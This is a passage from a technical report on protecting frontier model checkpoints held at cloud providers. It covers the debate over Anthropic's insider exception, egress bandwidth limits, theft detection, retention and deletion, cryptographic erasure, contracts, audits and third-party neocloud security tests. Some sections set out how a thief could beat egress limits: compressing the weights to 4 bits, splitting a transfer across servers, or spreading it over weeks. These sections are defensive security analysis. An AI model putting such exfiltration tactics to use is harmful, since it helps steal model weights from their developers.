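A public argument about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how much can depend on whether a provider's staff count as insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a set of protections for certain models, called the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard. Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and counted corporate espionage teams among those attackers.

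Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. He reasoned that weights are no more secure than the companies that host them, and that Claude's availability in many regions implied that its weights were in ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. A senior executive at one of these companies could order staff to give an espionage team physical access and alter the access logs. A competent team could then extract the weights from a running machine.

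He thought there was about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He objected that Anthropic wasn't doing something it had promised in the policy, though he didn't call its choice especially reckless.

Much of the disagreement is about an exception for insiders. According to Anthropic's list of changes, earlier versions of the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders as well as state-compromised ones. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request time-limited access. A provider's support engineer who can request an eight-hour session would fit that definition if "insider" includes people outside Anthropic, which Habryka thought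 it clearly didn't.

Anthropic's replies didn't settle the question. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, said the company applied the ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, but that he couldn't discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, first said the scenario was outside the policy's scope, and doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners. He later said he took the exception to cover people with authorized access to the weights. He said partner employees who could only reach the machines were in scope, and his impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them, though he didn't know all the details.

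Another participant cited Nitro in response, arguing that being next to a server doesn't give someone access to its data, and that AWS has no administrative bypass that an executive could order someone to use. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic's own paper on confidential computing described protections that data centres mostly lacked.

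The Nitro reply is strong against a lone employee who tries to log in. It is weaker against Habryka's scenario, because Redford and Kuan left physical attackers out of their review. They also gave no assurance about later changes to the system, whether voluntary or forced on AWS, and an executive's order could lead to such a change. Neither side published evidence about how Anthropic's weights are protected at any of the three companies, so it remains unclear whether Anthropic met the commitment. The argument was also about machines that run finished models, so the Nitro claim offers even less support for the security of checkpoints on a managed file system or in an object store.

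Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The old policy set required protections for each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't provide them, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which calls version 3.0 the most significant update so far. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic must now publish a roadmap of its planned protections, including those for security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July 2026, has chapters on the roadmap and on risk reports, and moves its notes on the ASLs to an appendix. Judging what Anthropic promises today therefore also requires reading the roadmap and the latest risk report, and the insider exception from version 2.2 may no longer apply.

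### How long it takes to move a model out

A thief inside the cluster still has to get the weights out of it. The developer can make this slow by limiting egress, the flow of data out of the protected network. This defence works well for weights because they are much larger than the logs, code and test results that normally need to leave.

The time a transfer takes is its size divided by its speed. The 2 TB weights-only file from the assumed run contains 16 trillion bits, so at 1 Gbit/s it takes

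16 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 16,000 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

| Copy (sizes and speeds assumed) | 10 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 200 GB/s storage path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full checkpoint, 12 TB | 111 days | 27 hours | 60 seconds |
| Weights-only file, 2 TB | 18.5 days | 4.4 hours | 10 seconds |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits, 0.5 TB | 4.6 days | 1.1 hours | 2.5 seconds |

The storage path has to be fast because the training run saves and restores checkpoints through it. The bandwidth limit therefore belongs at the edge of the protected network, where a low speed does little harm to training. The limit also makes support sessions less dangerous, because in eight hours an engineer could send out 3.6 TB at 1 Gbit/s but only 36 GB at 10 Mbit/s.

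The bottom row of the table shows how compression weakens the limit. People who run open models often round the weights to 4 bits each, which usually lowers quality somewhat but leaves a useful model. A thief could do the same before sending the weights out, and would then need a quarter of the time. A developer should therefore base the limit on the smallest version worth stealing.

Splitting a transfer across servers can weaken the limit further. If 1,000 servers may each send 10 Mbit/s, together they can send 10 Gbit/s and copy out the 2 TB file in 27 minutes, so the limit has to apply to their combined rate. A thief can also spread the transfer over time to stay below a daily alarm. At 40 GB a day, the 4-bit copy takes less than two weeks, so the monitoring software should add up outgoing data over weeks as well as days.

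A reasonable limit depends on how quickly the developer would notice a theft. If noticing and stopping it takes a time D, and the developer can tolerate losing a fraction f of a copy of size S, then

maximum speed = f × S ÷ D.

Suppose the developer can tolerate losing a tenth of the 0.5 TB copy, assuming that a tenth of a model is of little use. If detection takes a week, the limit is 0.66 Mbit/s, which would be very tight for a research team. Cutting detection time to a day raises the limit to 4.6 Mbit/s, which gives the same protection with less inconvenience.

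A finished model eventually has to leave storage, for instance to reach the servers that will run it for customers. Opening a temporary route to one destination, with two people approving it, is safer than setting the everyday transfer limit high enough to let the model through.

### Replication, backup and support links

The limit works only if it covers every route out of every system that holds a readable copy of a checkpoint. Developers often apply it to the GPU servers' internet connection but overlook the links that other systems use.

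Replication is the hardest traffic to fit within a bandwidth limit. In the assumed run, the developer copies one 12 TB checkpoint a day to an object store, which requires an average of 1.1 Gbit/s, more than 100 times a 10 Mbit/s limit. The developer can treat the object store as part of the protected network and let the copying run at full speed, but then it has to limit the routes out of the object store too. This is easy to forget because programs reach an object store by web requests. Someone with a valid key or pre-signed link might download a checkpoint through the provider's internet connection without passing through the cluster's firewall.

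If the object store belongs to a subcontractor, the developer may be unable to limit how data leaves it. Client-side encryption is then the better protection. A thief would need the key as well as the encrypted copies, so the speed at which those copies can leave does not need to be limited.

Checkpoints can also be stolen over backup links. Backup software normally moves large amounts of data at night, so an unusual transfer on such a link attracts little attention. Restricting the link to the backup system, and blocking the backup system from sending data anywhere else, removes most of the danger.

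Support connections often use a separate management network so that engineers can reach a server when its main network has failed. That network may have its own route out to the provider's offices or to a storage vendor. All traffic leaving by that route should count towards the limit, including the diagnostic files that engineers send out, because a dump of a server's memory can contain part of a checkpoint. CoreWeave encrypts traffic across its backbone, which protects against interception but doesn't limit what a system inside can send.

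The provider usually runs the switches and firewalls that enforce an egress limit, and its network administrators can presumably raise the limit. The limit is therefore a better defence against intruders, stolen accounts and the developer's own staff than against the provider. The developer can get some protection by requiring two-person approval for changes to the limit and by measuring outgoing traffic independently. A draft standard for SL5 goes further by keeping weights in isolated zones, but none of these measures stops someone from physically removing a disk.

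### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they do

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described the systems the company used to train its models. They ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and used Kubernetes. Several people had to approve access to storage that held model weights, and the permission expired after a set period. The storage connected to OpenAI's environment through private links, which reduced its exposure to the internet. Outgoing traffic could reach only destinations on an approved list.

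A list of approved destinations restricts where data can go but not how much can leave. It also works poorly for a destination that many customers share, such as a public object store, because a thief may have an account there too. OpenAI didn't mention a limit on transfer speed, but it withheld details of its monitoring, so an outsider can't tell whether it had one. It also said that research sometimes required exceptions to the rules, with other controls to compensate.

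The 2024 account mainly describes how OpenAI controls access by its own researchers and developers. The design relies on Azure to check identities and permissions, and the account doesn't cover what Microsoft's administrators could reach. The account is more than two years old, so it is more useful as an example of a design than as a guide to OpenAI's current security.

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it announced what it called preliminary controls on outbound bandwidth from the environments that hold its model weights, along with two-person authorization for access to the weights. It explained that the weights' large size helps the defender, as in the calculation above. It didn't publish the actual bandwidth limit, so it is impossible to say how many hours or weeks the controls would add to a theft.

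### Telling a theft from a restore

A limit only delays a theft, so someone has to notice the theft before it is complete. The obvious sign is a large read from the checkpoint storage, but a normal restore also reads every shard, often at high speed.

Total read volume is a poor guide to theft because routine restarts also read checkpoints. At Lablup's rate of one stop every 56 hours, the assumed 90-day run would restart about 38 times and read roughly 460 TB of checkpoints. Copying one full checkpoint would add less than 3% to that total. The extra read would be even harder to see on a cluster that fails every three hours, as Meta's did.

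Comparing each large read with the scheduler's records works better. A genuine restore follows the start of a training job, comes from the servers assigned to that job, and usually loads the newest checkpoint. Several kinds of read deserve a question:

- a full read when no job has just started
- a read by an account that has never loaded a checkpoint before
- a read of old checkpoints or snapshots that no current job needs
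- a single server reading all the shards, when each server in a normal restore reads only some of them

Evaluation jobs complicate this, since they start often and may load a whole model on one server. ByteDance's platform averaged about 109 rearranged checkpoints a day for evaluation, across all its models. If a rule wrongly flagged 1% of those loads, the security team would get about one false alarm a day, which is manageable. At 10%, the team would probably start to ignore the alarms. A separate account for evaluation jobs also makes their normal behaviour easier to define.

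A thief may read only a few shards a day so that no single read looks large. Monitoring software can catch this by tracking what share of a checkpoint's shards each account has read over the past month. An account that has read 80% of them but has no reason to restore the model should set off an alarm.

The developer can make theft easier to detect with a decoy, a folder that looks like a valuable checkpoint but contains meaningless numbers. If no job or backup program is set up to open the folder, almost any read is suspicious. A thief who knows which folder is real will avoid the decoy, so it works better against intruders than against the training team.

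On rented storage, the provider usually collects these read records. A storage administrator may be able to read data in ways that the ordinary file log doesn't capture. If the developer encrypts checkpoints on its own machines, its key service provides a second record, because a thief still needs the data key to use the files. Using one data key per checkpoint makes that record easy to read, because each server that joins a restore makes one request.

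Good monitoring can stop the transfer out, but it will rarely stop the read itself, which may take only ten seconds. If the team needs a day to confirm an alarm, a thief limited to 10 Mbit/s will have sent 108 GB by then, about 5% of the 2 TB file or 22% of the 4-bit version. At 1 Gbit/s, the thief would have sent all of either file within five hours.

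## Keeping, copying and deleting checkpoints

Deleting old checkpoints protects them from theft better than any access rule or egress limit, because a thief can't copy a checkpoint that no longer exists. But a developer has good reasons to keep some of them, and deleting a file often leaves readable copies elsewhere. The developer should decide in advance how long to keep each copy and how to destroy it afterwards.

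### Setting a retention schedule

A retention schedule gives every stored checkpoint a purpose, an owner and an expiry date. Most checkpoints are kept for recovery, branching into later training, evaluation and safety research, or legal and incident records.

A run usually needs its recovery copies only briefly. On Lablup's cluster, the median downtime was 1.9 hours when software retried the job and 3.3 hours when people restarted it, so a typical restart needed only the newest checkpoint. Older checkpoints help with problems that take longer to notice, such as corrupted training data. Recovery copies have little use once the final model has passed its tests.

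Branching copies are starting points for later training. The last checkpoint of pre-training is the most valuable, since a developer may redo the later stages from it several times. Many runs make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end, so a developer that may want to continue pre-training on new data should keep one checkpoint from before the adjustments start to shrink. Storing these copies costs far less than repeating the run. The case for deleting them becomes strong when a newer model has replaced the old one and nobody plans to build on the old one.

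Researchers use evaluation copies to study when a capability or a harmful behaviour first appeared. To recover a deleted checkpoint, they would have to repeat the training and might still not get the same one, which is a reason to keep a few from across the run. But most checkpoints lack the final model's safety training, which is a reason not to keep many.

A lawsuit or a security investigation may oblige a developer to keep certain checkpoints. The July draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a US government guide to destroying data, urges organisations to consult the people responsible for records and privacy before they destroy anything. Logs and dataset records may be enough to answer a legal question without the weights, but the developer's lawyers should decide that. Hashes of deleted shards are also worth keeping, because they could identify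 a stolen copy that surfaces later if the thief hasn't altered the files.

For the assumed 90-day run, a schedule might look like this:

| Purpose (all figures assumed) | Copies to keep | Optimizer state | When to delete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery | Newest five, and one a day for the last 14 days | Keep | 30 days after the run, if the final model has passed its tests |
| Branching | End of pre-training, and one from before the adjustments shrink | Keep until the next stages are finished | When a newer model replaces this one |
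| Evaluation and safety research | One every two weeks | Drop immediately | When the study ends, with a review every six months |
| Legal and incident records | Only the checkpoints the lawyers name | Keep unless the lawyers agree to drop it | When the lawyers lift the hold |

Under these rules, the recovery copies never exceed 19 full checkpoints, or 228 TB. The earlier rule of keeping one checkpoint from every day left 95 checkpoints, or 1,140 TB.

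A developer can drop the optimizer state once nobody needs to resume training from exactly that point. Evaluation never uses it, and later training stages often start with a fresh optimizer. A developer that plans further training can keep the exact 32-bit weights, which take 4 TB for a trillion parameters, twice as much as the 16-bit version. Dropping the optimizer state saves space and keeps a thief from resuming the run smoothly. But it also creates a new file that is easier to steal, and the developer still has to delete the full checkpoint.

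Storage systems can carry out much of the schedule automatically. CoreWeave's *Lifecycle policies* describes rules that delete files from its object store at a set age. A rule can select files by folder, tag or size, but can't exclude any, so a developer can't write a rule that deletes everything except files on legal hold. If two expiry rules match the same file, the shorter period applies. A 30-day rule for a whole bucket would therefore delete a pre-training checkpoint that the developer meant to keep for a year.

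The simplest solution is to use a separate bucket for each purpose and apply one expiration rule to everything in it, so that files expire even if someone forgot to label them. CoreWeave counts a file's age from its creation in the object store, so copying an old checkpoint into another bucket probably resets its age to zero.

### Why a deleted checkpoint may still be readable

On a parallel file system, deleted checkpoints most commonly remain recoverable because snapshots containing them haven't yet expired. CoreWeave gives customers direct control over snapshots on its dedicated VAST clusters, so they can shorten how long snapshots are kept. On its shared file system, CoreWeave says a customer may be able to recover even an entire deleted volume by reconnecting it or restoring an earlier snapshot.

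Object stores have a similar feature called versioning, which keeps the old version when someone overwrites or deletes a file. MinIO's *Object Locking and Immutability*, the documentation for another widely used object store, shows that an ordinary delete request in a versioned bucket only adds a marker on top of the earlier versions, which stay in place. CoreWeave's expiry rules have the same effect. The checkpoint disappears from the normal listing, but anyone allowed to read old versions can still get it.

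Some services add a recovery period after deletion. Google Cloud's *Soft delete* gives a default of seven days, which customers can extend to 90 days or switch off. Nobody can read a deleted file directly during this period, but someone with permission to restore it can restore and then read it. Changing the setting affects only later deletions, so a developer that wants a short period has to set it before deleting its checkpoints. CoreWeave documents no default period for old versions, which stay until someone deletes them or the customer adds a rule to delete them.

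These periods can add up. On Google Cloud, deleting a file in a versioned bucket turns it into an old version, and deleting the old version starts the recovery period. If a developer removes old versions after 30 days and the recovery period is seven days, a checkpoint remains recoverable for 37 days after it is first deleted. The timing of deletion rules adds a little more time. In CoreWeave's example, a file uploaded at 14:00 on day 1 under a seven-day rule becomes eligible for deletion at midnight at the start of day 9.

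Programs often send a large file to an object store in parts. If the upload fails, the finished parts can remain in storage without appearing as a file, which makes them easy to miss. CoreWeave's *AI Object Storage lifecycle and bucket cleanup* therefore lists unfinished uploads among the things a customer must remove to empty a bucket, along with current files, old versions and delete markers.

Replicas in other regions need their own check after a deletion, because replication software may copy new files but not deletions. This keeps a mistaken deletion in one region from destroying both copies. Backups are meant to outlast the original and follow their own schedule.

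Local caches can also keep parts of a checkpoint after the original is deleted. CoreWeave's LOTA caches files on CPU servers as well as GPU servers, so a copy may be on a machine that wasn't used for training. A developer should ask how long data can stay in the cache and whether deleting the original also clears the cached copy.

Data can remain on disks after the storage system can no longer reach it. Red Hat's *Data Retention* warns that deleting an object from Ceph makes it unrecoverable through the system but may leave remnants on the disks until new data overwrites them. Drives that fail and leave the building pose the same problem, because a broken drive may not respond to any erase command while its chips or platters still hold readable data. Chandramouli and Hibbard treat a drive exchanged under warranty as outside the organisation's control if it isn't coming back, so the provider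 should destroy failed drives instead of returning them for credit.

### Overwriting, purging and destroying

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the current edition of its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the second revision of Special Publication 800-88, on 26 September 2025. According to NIST's note on the guide, the new edition focuses on running an organisation-wide programme. For most techniques, it refers readers to IEEE 2883, an industry standard, or to another approved standard.

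The guide describes three methods of destroying data, which Chandramouli and Hibbard define in the draft. Clearing protects against simple recovery through the drive's normal interface. Purging makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory, but may leave the drive usable. Destroying gives the same protection and leaves the drive unable to store data. BitRaser's *NIST 800 88 R2 Media Sanitization Guidelines*, a summary by a company that sells erasure software, lists the same three methods for the final edition.

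| Technique | Method | How it works | On a provider's shared storage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overwriting | Usually clear | Writes new data over every location the user can reach | Unreliable, since the system may put the new data somewhere else |
| Drive's own erase command | Purge | Erases all areas of the drive, including spare ones | Only the provider can run it, and it erases every tenant's data |
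| Physical destruction | Destroy | Melts, burns or breaks down the drive | Only the provider can do it, usually to failed or retired drives |
| Cryptographic erasure | Purge | Destroys every copy of the key | The developer can do it alone if it controls all the keys |

Clearing is too weak for frontier weights, because the draft assumes that a state can afford the laboratory techniques that clearing doesn't protect against. Overwriting works particularly poorly on flash drives, which spread writes across spare areas that the user can't address. In the draft's example, a drive shows the user 900 GB but may hold data in all 1,024 GB of its physical space. Repeating the overwrite many times, as organisations once did, adds very little protection.

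The draft also discourages shredding or pulverising drives except for the least sensitive data, because modern drives store data so densely that fragments may still be worth examining. A provider that advertises on-site shredding should therefore explain how small the pieces are or what it does with them afterwards.

When one tenant leaves a shared drive, the provider can't erase the whole drive without destroying other customers' data. Chandramouli and Hibbard accept that a data centre may erase only part of a drive in this case, though they prefer erasing the whole device because data may have spread outside the expected area. They conclude that cryptographic erasure may be the only workable way to purge cloud storage.

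### Conditions for cryptographic erasure

Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of its key. It affects all the encrypted copies at once, including those in snapshots, backups and failed drives, even if the developer doesn't know where they are. But it works only under certain conditions.

Cryptographic erasure, which means destroying the encryption key, works only if the checkpoint was encrypted from the first write. If a developer turns on encryption halfway through a run, old plaintext may remain on the disks, where it can be read without the key. The draft advises against cryptographic erasure whenever an organisation doesn't know whether it stored plaintext before turning on encryption.

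Every other copy of the key must also be gone, including the backup kept in case of accidental loss, any data key still in a server's memory, and any copy an intruder has taken. BitRaser reports that the final edition treats backed-up or externally stored keys as a reason for caution, while NIST says the edition clarifies when externally managed keys may be acceptable. A customer-held key can therefore qualify if the developer can account for every copy.

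There must also be no plaintext copy elsewhere. An evaluation team's weights-only file or a checkpoint on a researcher's laptop remains readable even if the key is destroyed, so this method needs a complete inventory as much as any other does.

The key arrangement also has to suit the retention schedule. Snapshots and backups contain the wrapped data keys stored beside the shards, so deleting those keys from the folder still leaves copies. To make a checkpoint unreadable, the developer has to destroy the wrapping key, so it should use a separate wrapping key for each group of checkpoints it expects to delete together. One per week would mean 13 keys for the assumed run. The developer can re-wrap the data keys of any checkpoint it decides to keep.

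Encrypted data may survive for years, so the encryption also has to remain secure for that long. BitRaser gives the final edition's minimum as 128 bits of security. A newer concern is how much data one key covers. *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2025 standard for AES-XTS, the cipher in most self-encrypting drives, recommends at most 1 TiB (about 1.1 TB) per key and forbids more than 256 TiB (about 281 TB). The assumed run's 1,140 TB is about four times the maximum for a single key.

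### One deletion from request to proof

Suppose a developer wants to delete one checkpoint from a file system that takes a snapshot at 01:00 every day and keeps it for 30 days. A backup runs at 02:00, and each backup is kept for 90 days in an object store with a seven-day recovery period. All dates and settings are assumptions. The table compares a checkpoint that the developer never encrypted with one that it encrypted from the first write, using a wrapping key that no other checkpoint shares.

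| Date in 2027 | Event | Unencrypted checkpoint | Encrypted checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | The owner requests deletion, and staff list the copies and check for legal holds | Readable everywhere | Readable with the key |
| 3 March, noon | After two people approve, staff delete the files and destroy the key and its backup | Readable in snapshots and backups | Unreadable once cached data keys are gone |
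| 2 April | The last snapshot containing the files expires | Readable in backups | Unreadable |
| 1 June | The last backup containing the files expires | Recoverable for seven more days | Unreadable |
| 8 June | The recovery period ends | No copy reachable through the storage system | No encrypted copy reachable either |

The unencrypted checkpoint stays recoverable for 97 days after its deletion, and remnants may last longer on the disks. Several ordinary events could extend this period. For example, if the backup software also copies the snapshot folder, it could make another copy on 1 April. That copy would be kept until 30 June, when its recovery period would begin. The developer therefore needs to know exactly what the backup covers.

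The encrypted checkpoint becomes unreadable within about an hour if the storage and training systems cache keys no longer than that. The key service may also wait before destroying the key. AWS's service, for example, waits 30 days by default and allows a minimum of seven. During that time nobody can use the key, but an administrator can cancel the deletion. Erasure would be complete on 2 April with the default wait, or on 10 March with the minimum.

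Proof is harder to obtain than a completed deletion. The draft's certificate for an erased drive records the model and serial number, the technique, the tool and its version, how someone checked the result, and who signed it, when and where. A tenant on shared storage usually doesn't know which drives held its files, so it has to record other things:

- the checkpoint's training step, its location and the hashes of its shards
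- the identifier of the wrapping key, and the log entries for its destruction and for its backup's
- the systems searched for plaintext copies, and what staff found there
- the expiry dates of the last snapshot and backup, with a check on each date that they have gone

On 4 March, the team could also restore the files from the previous day's snapshot and confirm that it can no longer decrypt them. This is a useful test of the procedure, but it can't rule out a forgotten copy of the key. In January 2026, Chandramouli and colleagues listed what counts as "proof" of erasure as an open question, and an IEEE guide for cloud storage was still in development. For now, a careful record of this kind is probably the best evidence a tenant can produce.

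### The end of a lease and a provider's insolvency

A developer should delete its checkpoints and destroy their keys before a lease ends, while its staff can still log in and check the result. After that, the developer has to rely on the provider. Law Insider's *Common use of Processed Customer Data Clause in Contracts* reproduces a CoreWeave contract that lets the customer request deletion of all its data, including existing copies, when the term ends. CoreWeave then complies after a recovery period, but the published version omits the period's maximum length. The developer should send this request rather than assume that deletion is automatic.

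Notice periods can be shorter than backup retention periods. CoreWeave's *EU Data Act Addendum* lets the customers it covers end their service at any time with two months' notice. In the worked example, a developer that gave notice and deleted the unencrypted checkpoint on 3 March would be out of the contract by early May, but the backup would remain recoverable until 8 June. The developer would do better to keep checkpoints out of the provider's backup from the start, or to encrypt them.

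Rented servers go to another tenant after the lease, and some leave the developer's control long before it ends. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a large job. If such a server is removed for repair, any shards on its local disks go with it. Before returning a server, the developer should destroy the keys for its local disks and ask the provider to purge the disks. Turning off the power clears ordinary memory, but a restart may not clear all of it, so a full shutdown is safer. The developer can ask the provider to show that it does the same between tenants, and can test the machines it receives.

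A developer can rely much less on a provider's promises if the provider becomes insolvent. The people who knew how to erase the storage may have left, and whoever takes control of the company may have neither the money nor the expertise to delete the data as the contract requires. Lenders sometimes have a claim on the servers, and a landlord may lock the building over unpaid rent. Drives could then sit in storage or go to a buyer with checkpoints still on them. The rules differ between countries, so a developer should get legal advice on who would own the drives and whether the developer could have them destroyed.

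Client-side encryption with a key the developer holds is the best protection, because the developer can make the data unreadable by destroying the key, without anyone's cooperation. If the storage system does the decrypting, the data stays readable after the key is destroyed until the system's cached keys expire. The developer also needs a copy of its important checkpoints with another company. Otherwise, it could lose the whole run in a sudden shutdown, however well it protected the files from theft.

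### Immutable backups and prompt deletion

An immutable backup is a copy that nobody can change or delete for a fixed period, even with an administrator's password. It protects against sabotage by an intruder or a dishonest employee. MinIO offers locks with a set duration and legal holds without an end date. On Google Cloud, a file deleted after its lock ends can still be recovered for seven days by default, so a file with a 30-day lock is kept for at least 37 days.

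The risk of sabotage justifies keeping some locked copies. On CoreWeave, a bucket's lifecycle rules can delete data automatically even when its access rules forbid deletion, so anyone who can edit the lifecycle rules may be able to empty the bucket. CoreWeave advises customers to restrict who can edit them.

At the assumed $2 per GPU-hour, a 90-day run on 10,000 GPUs costs about $43 million. If a saboteur deletes every checkpoint on the last day and stops the run, the developer loses nearly all of that. If the developer keeps one locked copy a week, it loses at most a week's training, or about $3.4 million. If each lock lasts 30 days, no more than five copies are locked at once, taking up 60 TB. The lock should last longer than the developer expects to take to notice sabotage. Otherwise, an attacker could quietly damage the checkpoints and wait for the locks on the good copies to expire.

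A thief who reaches the locked copies can read them until the lock expires, and the developer can't delete them even if it learns of the intruder. Encrypting the files before locking them mostly solves this problem, because the developer can destroy the key if it needs to make the copies unreadable early.

A saboteur who can destroy the encryption key can make the backup unreadable, so the key needs its own well-guarded backup and a short waiting period before it can be destroyed. A few small keys are easier to protect than hundreds of terabytes, so for most developers the best arrangement is probably a handful of encrypted copies, locked against deletion for about a month. Longer locks make sense mainly for checkpoints under a legal hold. Locking every checkpoint would keep hundreds of unneeded copies in storage and add almost nothing to recovery.

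## Checking the provider's claims by contract, audit and test

Many of the protections described so far depend on the provider doing what it says. A tenant usually can't see who has an administrator's password for the storage, or whether the rules that keep other tenants out work. The tenant can put the provider's promises into a contract and read the auditors' findings, but a contract mostly helps after something has gone wrong, and an audit covers a past period. A developer with valuable checkpoints should therefore also test the storage before using it.

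### Terms to fix in the contract

A promise of "industry-standard security" is hard to enforce, because the customer and the provider can disagree about what would breach it. The terms below are specific enough to check.

| Subject | What the contract should fix | What the provider should supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location of copies | The sites and systems that may hold checkpoints, replicas, snapshots and backups | A current list, and a request for consent before adding a location |
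| Staff and subcontractors | Which roles at which companies may reach the files, from which countries, and who approves each session | The companies' names, and a log of every session |
| Key control | Who holds the wrapping key, and how long the storage may keep working keys in memory | A timed demonstration that revocation works |
| Notice of breaches | A deadline in hours, counted from the first suspicion | A contact who answers at night |
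| Deletion | A date by which each kind of copy will be gone, including backups and failed drives | A signed record of what the provider erased and how |
| Right to test | Permission to test isolation between the customer's own accounts, at the start and after major changes | A second account and an agreed time |

Cloud contracts often attach their strictest duties to personal data, because privacy law requires it, and model weights are not usually personal data. The contract's definition of protected data should therefore name checkpoint shards, weights-only files, snapshots, backups and encrypted copies. CoreWeave's contract with Meta has an exhibit on security standards separate from its exhibits on data protection and privacy. In a contract with this structure, the duties for checkpoints belong in the security exhibit.

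The deadline for reporting a breach should reflect how fast a thief could send data out. If the contract allows 72 hours and egress is limited to 10 Mbit/s, a thief could send out 324 GB in that time, which is 16% of the assumed 2 TB weights-only file or 65% of the 4-bit version. The deadline should also run from when the provider first suspects a breach, since confirming one can take days.

The same duties have to bind subcontractors. If another company runs the object store under the neocloud's brand, a contract with the neocloud alone may give the developer no direct claim against the company that stores the files.

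Compensation is a poor remedy for model theft, because providers commonly cap their liability at some multiple of recent fees and no payment can make a stolen model secret again. A customer negotiating a contract would probably gain more from the rights to refuse a support session, revoke a key or leave early than from a higher cap.

Large customers negotiate their own terms, and the public sees only some of them. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI is for a "bare metal environment". CoreWeave filed the agreement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) but left out passages that it treats as confidential, so a smaller customer can't see everything OpenAI got and ask for the same.

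AWS and CoreWeave make different promises in their published terms. In its service terms, AWS promises that its staff have no access to customers' content on Nitro servers. In its customer agreement, it also commits to keeping content in the regions the customer chose, unless the law requires otherwise. CoreWeave states in its documentation that its staff have no standing access, so a customer should copy that statement into the contract. CoreWeave's published contract lets the customer request deletion when the term ends. AWS instead agrees that, for 30 days after termination, it won't remove content because the agreement has ended. That helps a customer who is still moving out, but it doesn't set a date by which every copy will be gone.

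### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 reports cover

Providers usually answer questions about security with a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate or both. A SOC 2 report contains an independent accountant's opinion on a company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report is much better evidence because the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

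ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate means an outside auditor found a working system for identifying risks, choosing controls and reviewing them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. It is only a page or two long, so a customer should also ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the provider chose and explains any it left out.

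Both are reasonable evidence that a company has good habits, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave, but weak evidence that it keeps tenants' storage isolated. To check who can reach the storage, an auditor might compare a sample of access approvals with the written procedure and look at the settings of one system, but wouldn't normally log in as one tenant and try to read another's files.

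Four parts of a SOC 2 report deserve close reading:

- the description of the system, which should name the storage product and the site the developer will use
- the list of subcontractors that the auditor left out, such as a landlord or a storage company
- the controls that the provider expects the customer to operate
- the exceptions, where a control failed the auditor's test

An audit report also covers only a fixed period. If a report covers 2026 and the provider builds a cluster in March 2027, no auditor has examined that cluster. Engineers in a hurry are most likely to skip a step when they build a new cluster.

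### SemiAnalysis's tests of 25 providers

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, has looked for such mistakes directly. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes extensive tests of 32 clusters at 25 providers between April and July 2026, and lighter checks at many more.

The testers worked from a customer's position, on clusters the providers gave them. They compared the installed software with public lists of known flaws and checked how the provider had configured it. They also interviewed providers and customers about their designs, including storage. They developed no new attacks, and some of the public descriptions they used were more than three years old. They used AI models to help build demonstrations. The testers gave providers 90 days to fix each fault, and they report that every provider either confirmed a fix in writing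 or had one the testers could verify.

Three findings concern storage directly:

- Some storage servers didn't correctly enforce the rules on which accounts may use which volumes.
- Some providers had set up the storage network wrongly. A tenant should see only a virtual network of its own, but customers could reach the physical network underneath, which carries everyone's traffic.
- Monitoring dashboards showed how much space other tenants were using, broken down by directory.

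Nanos and colleagues describe the volume and network faults in only a line each and do not say how many providers had them. They list both among the ways they saw metadata, which is information about other tenants' files and machines rather than the contents. The published evidence therefore shows weak storage controls, but not that anyone read stored files through them. Even so, if the storage uses basic NFS, which trusts the user ID that a client sends, a tenant who reached another tenant's volume through either fault could face little further protection.

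At one provider, the testers had four servers, but their dashboard also showed a machine belonging to someone else. After reporting this, they found that the dashboard fetched its figures with a key that could read every tenant's measurements and logs, and that tenants' data was separated only in the display. The exposed information included project names, GPU activity and file-system use. The tenants included banks, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

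Figures on file-system use are sensitive for a model developer, even though they contain no weights, because they can reveal a model's size. A change in how often a directory grows may also mean that a new stage of training has begun. A thief could learn from these figures which directory to look for.

### Cases that went beyond metadata

At some providers, the testers could read other tenants' data. They mention servers running models for the public, where the provider hadn't set Kubernetes to block traffic between tenants. They also escaped from containers and gained root on the machine underneath. Their summary mentions escapes from virtual machines too, but in the container escape they describe in detail, that machine was itself a virtual machine, and they went no further.

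The most serious case combined several faults at one provider. Tenants shared servers and the software that controls them, all of it more than two years out of date, and a management service on every server had a public address. The testers took an afternoon to build a demonstration that ran commands inside another tenant's environment. The provider had set up a second tenant for this purpose, so the testers owned both.

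Someone who can run commands as another tenant can usually read whatever that tenant's jobs can read, which may well include the checkpoint folder. Nanos and colleagues don't report trying this on a real customer's checkpoints, and they give no evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier checkpoint from a neocloud.

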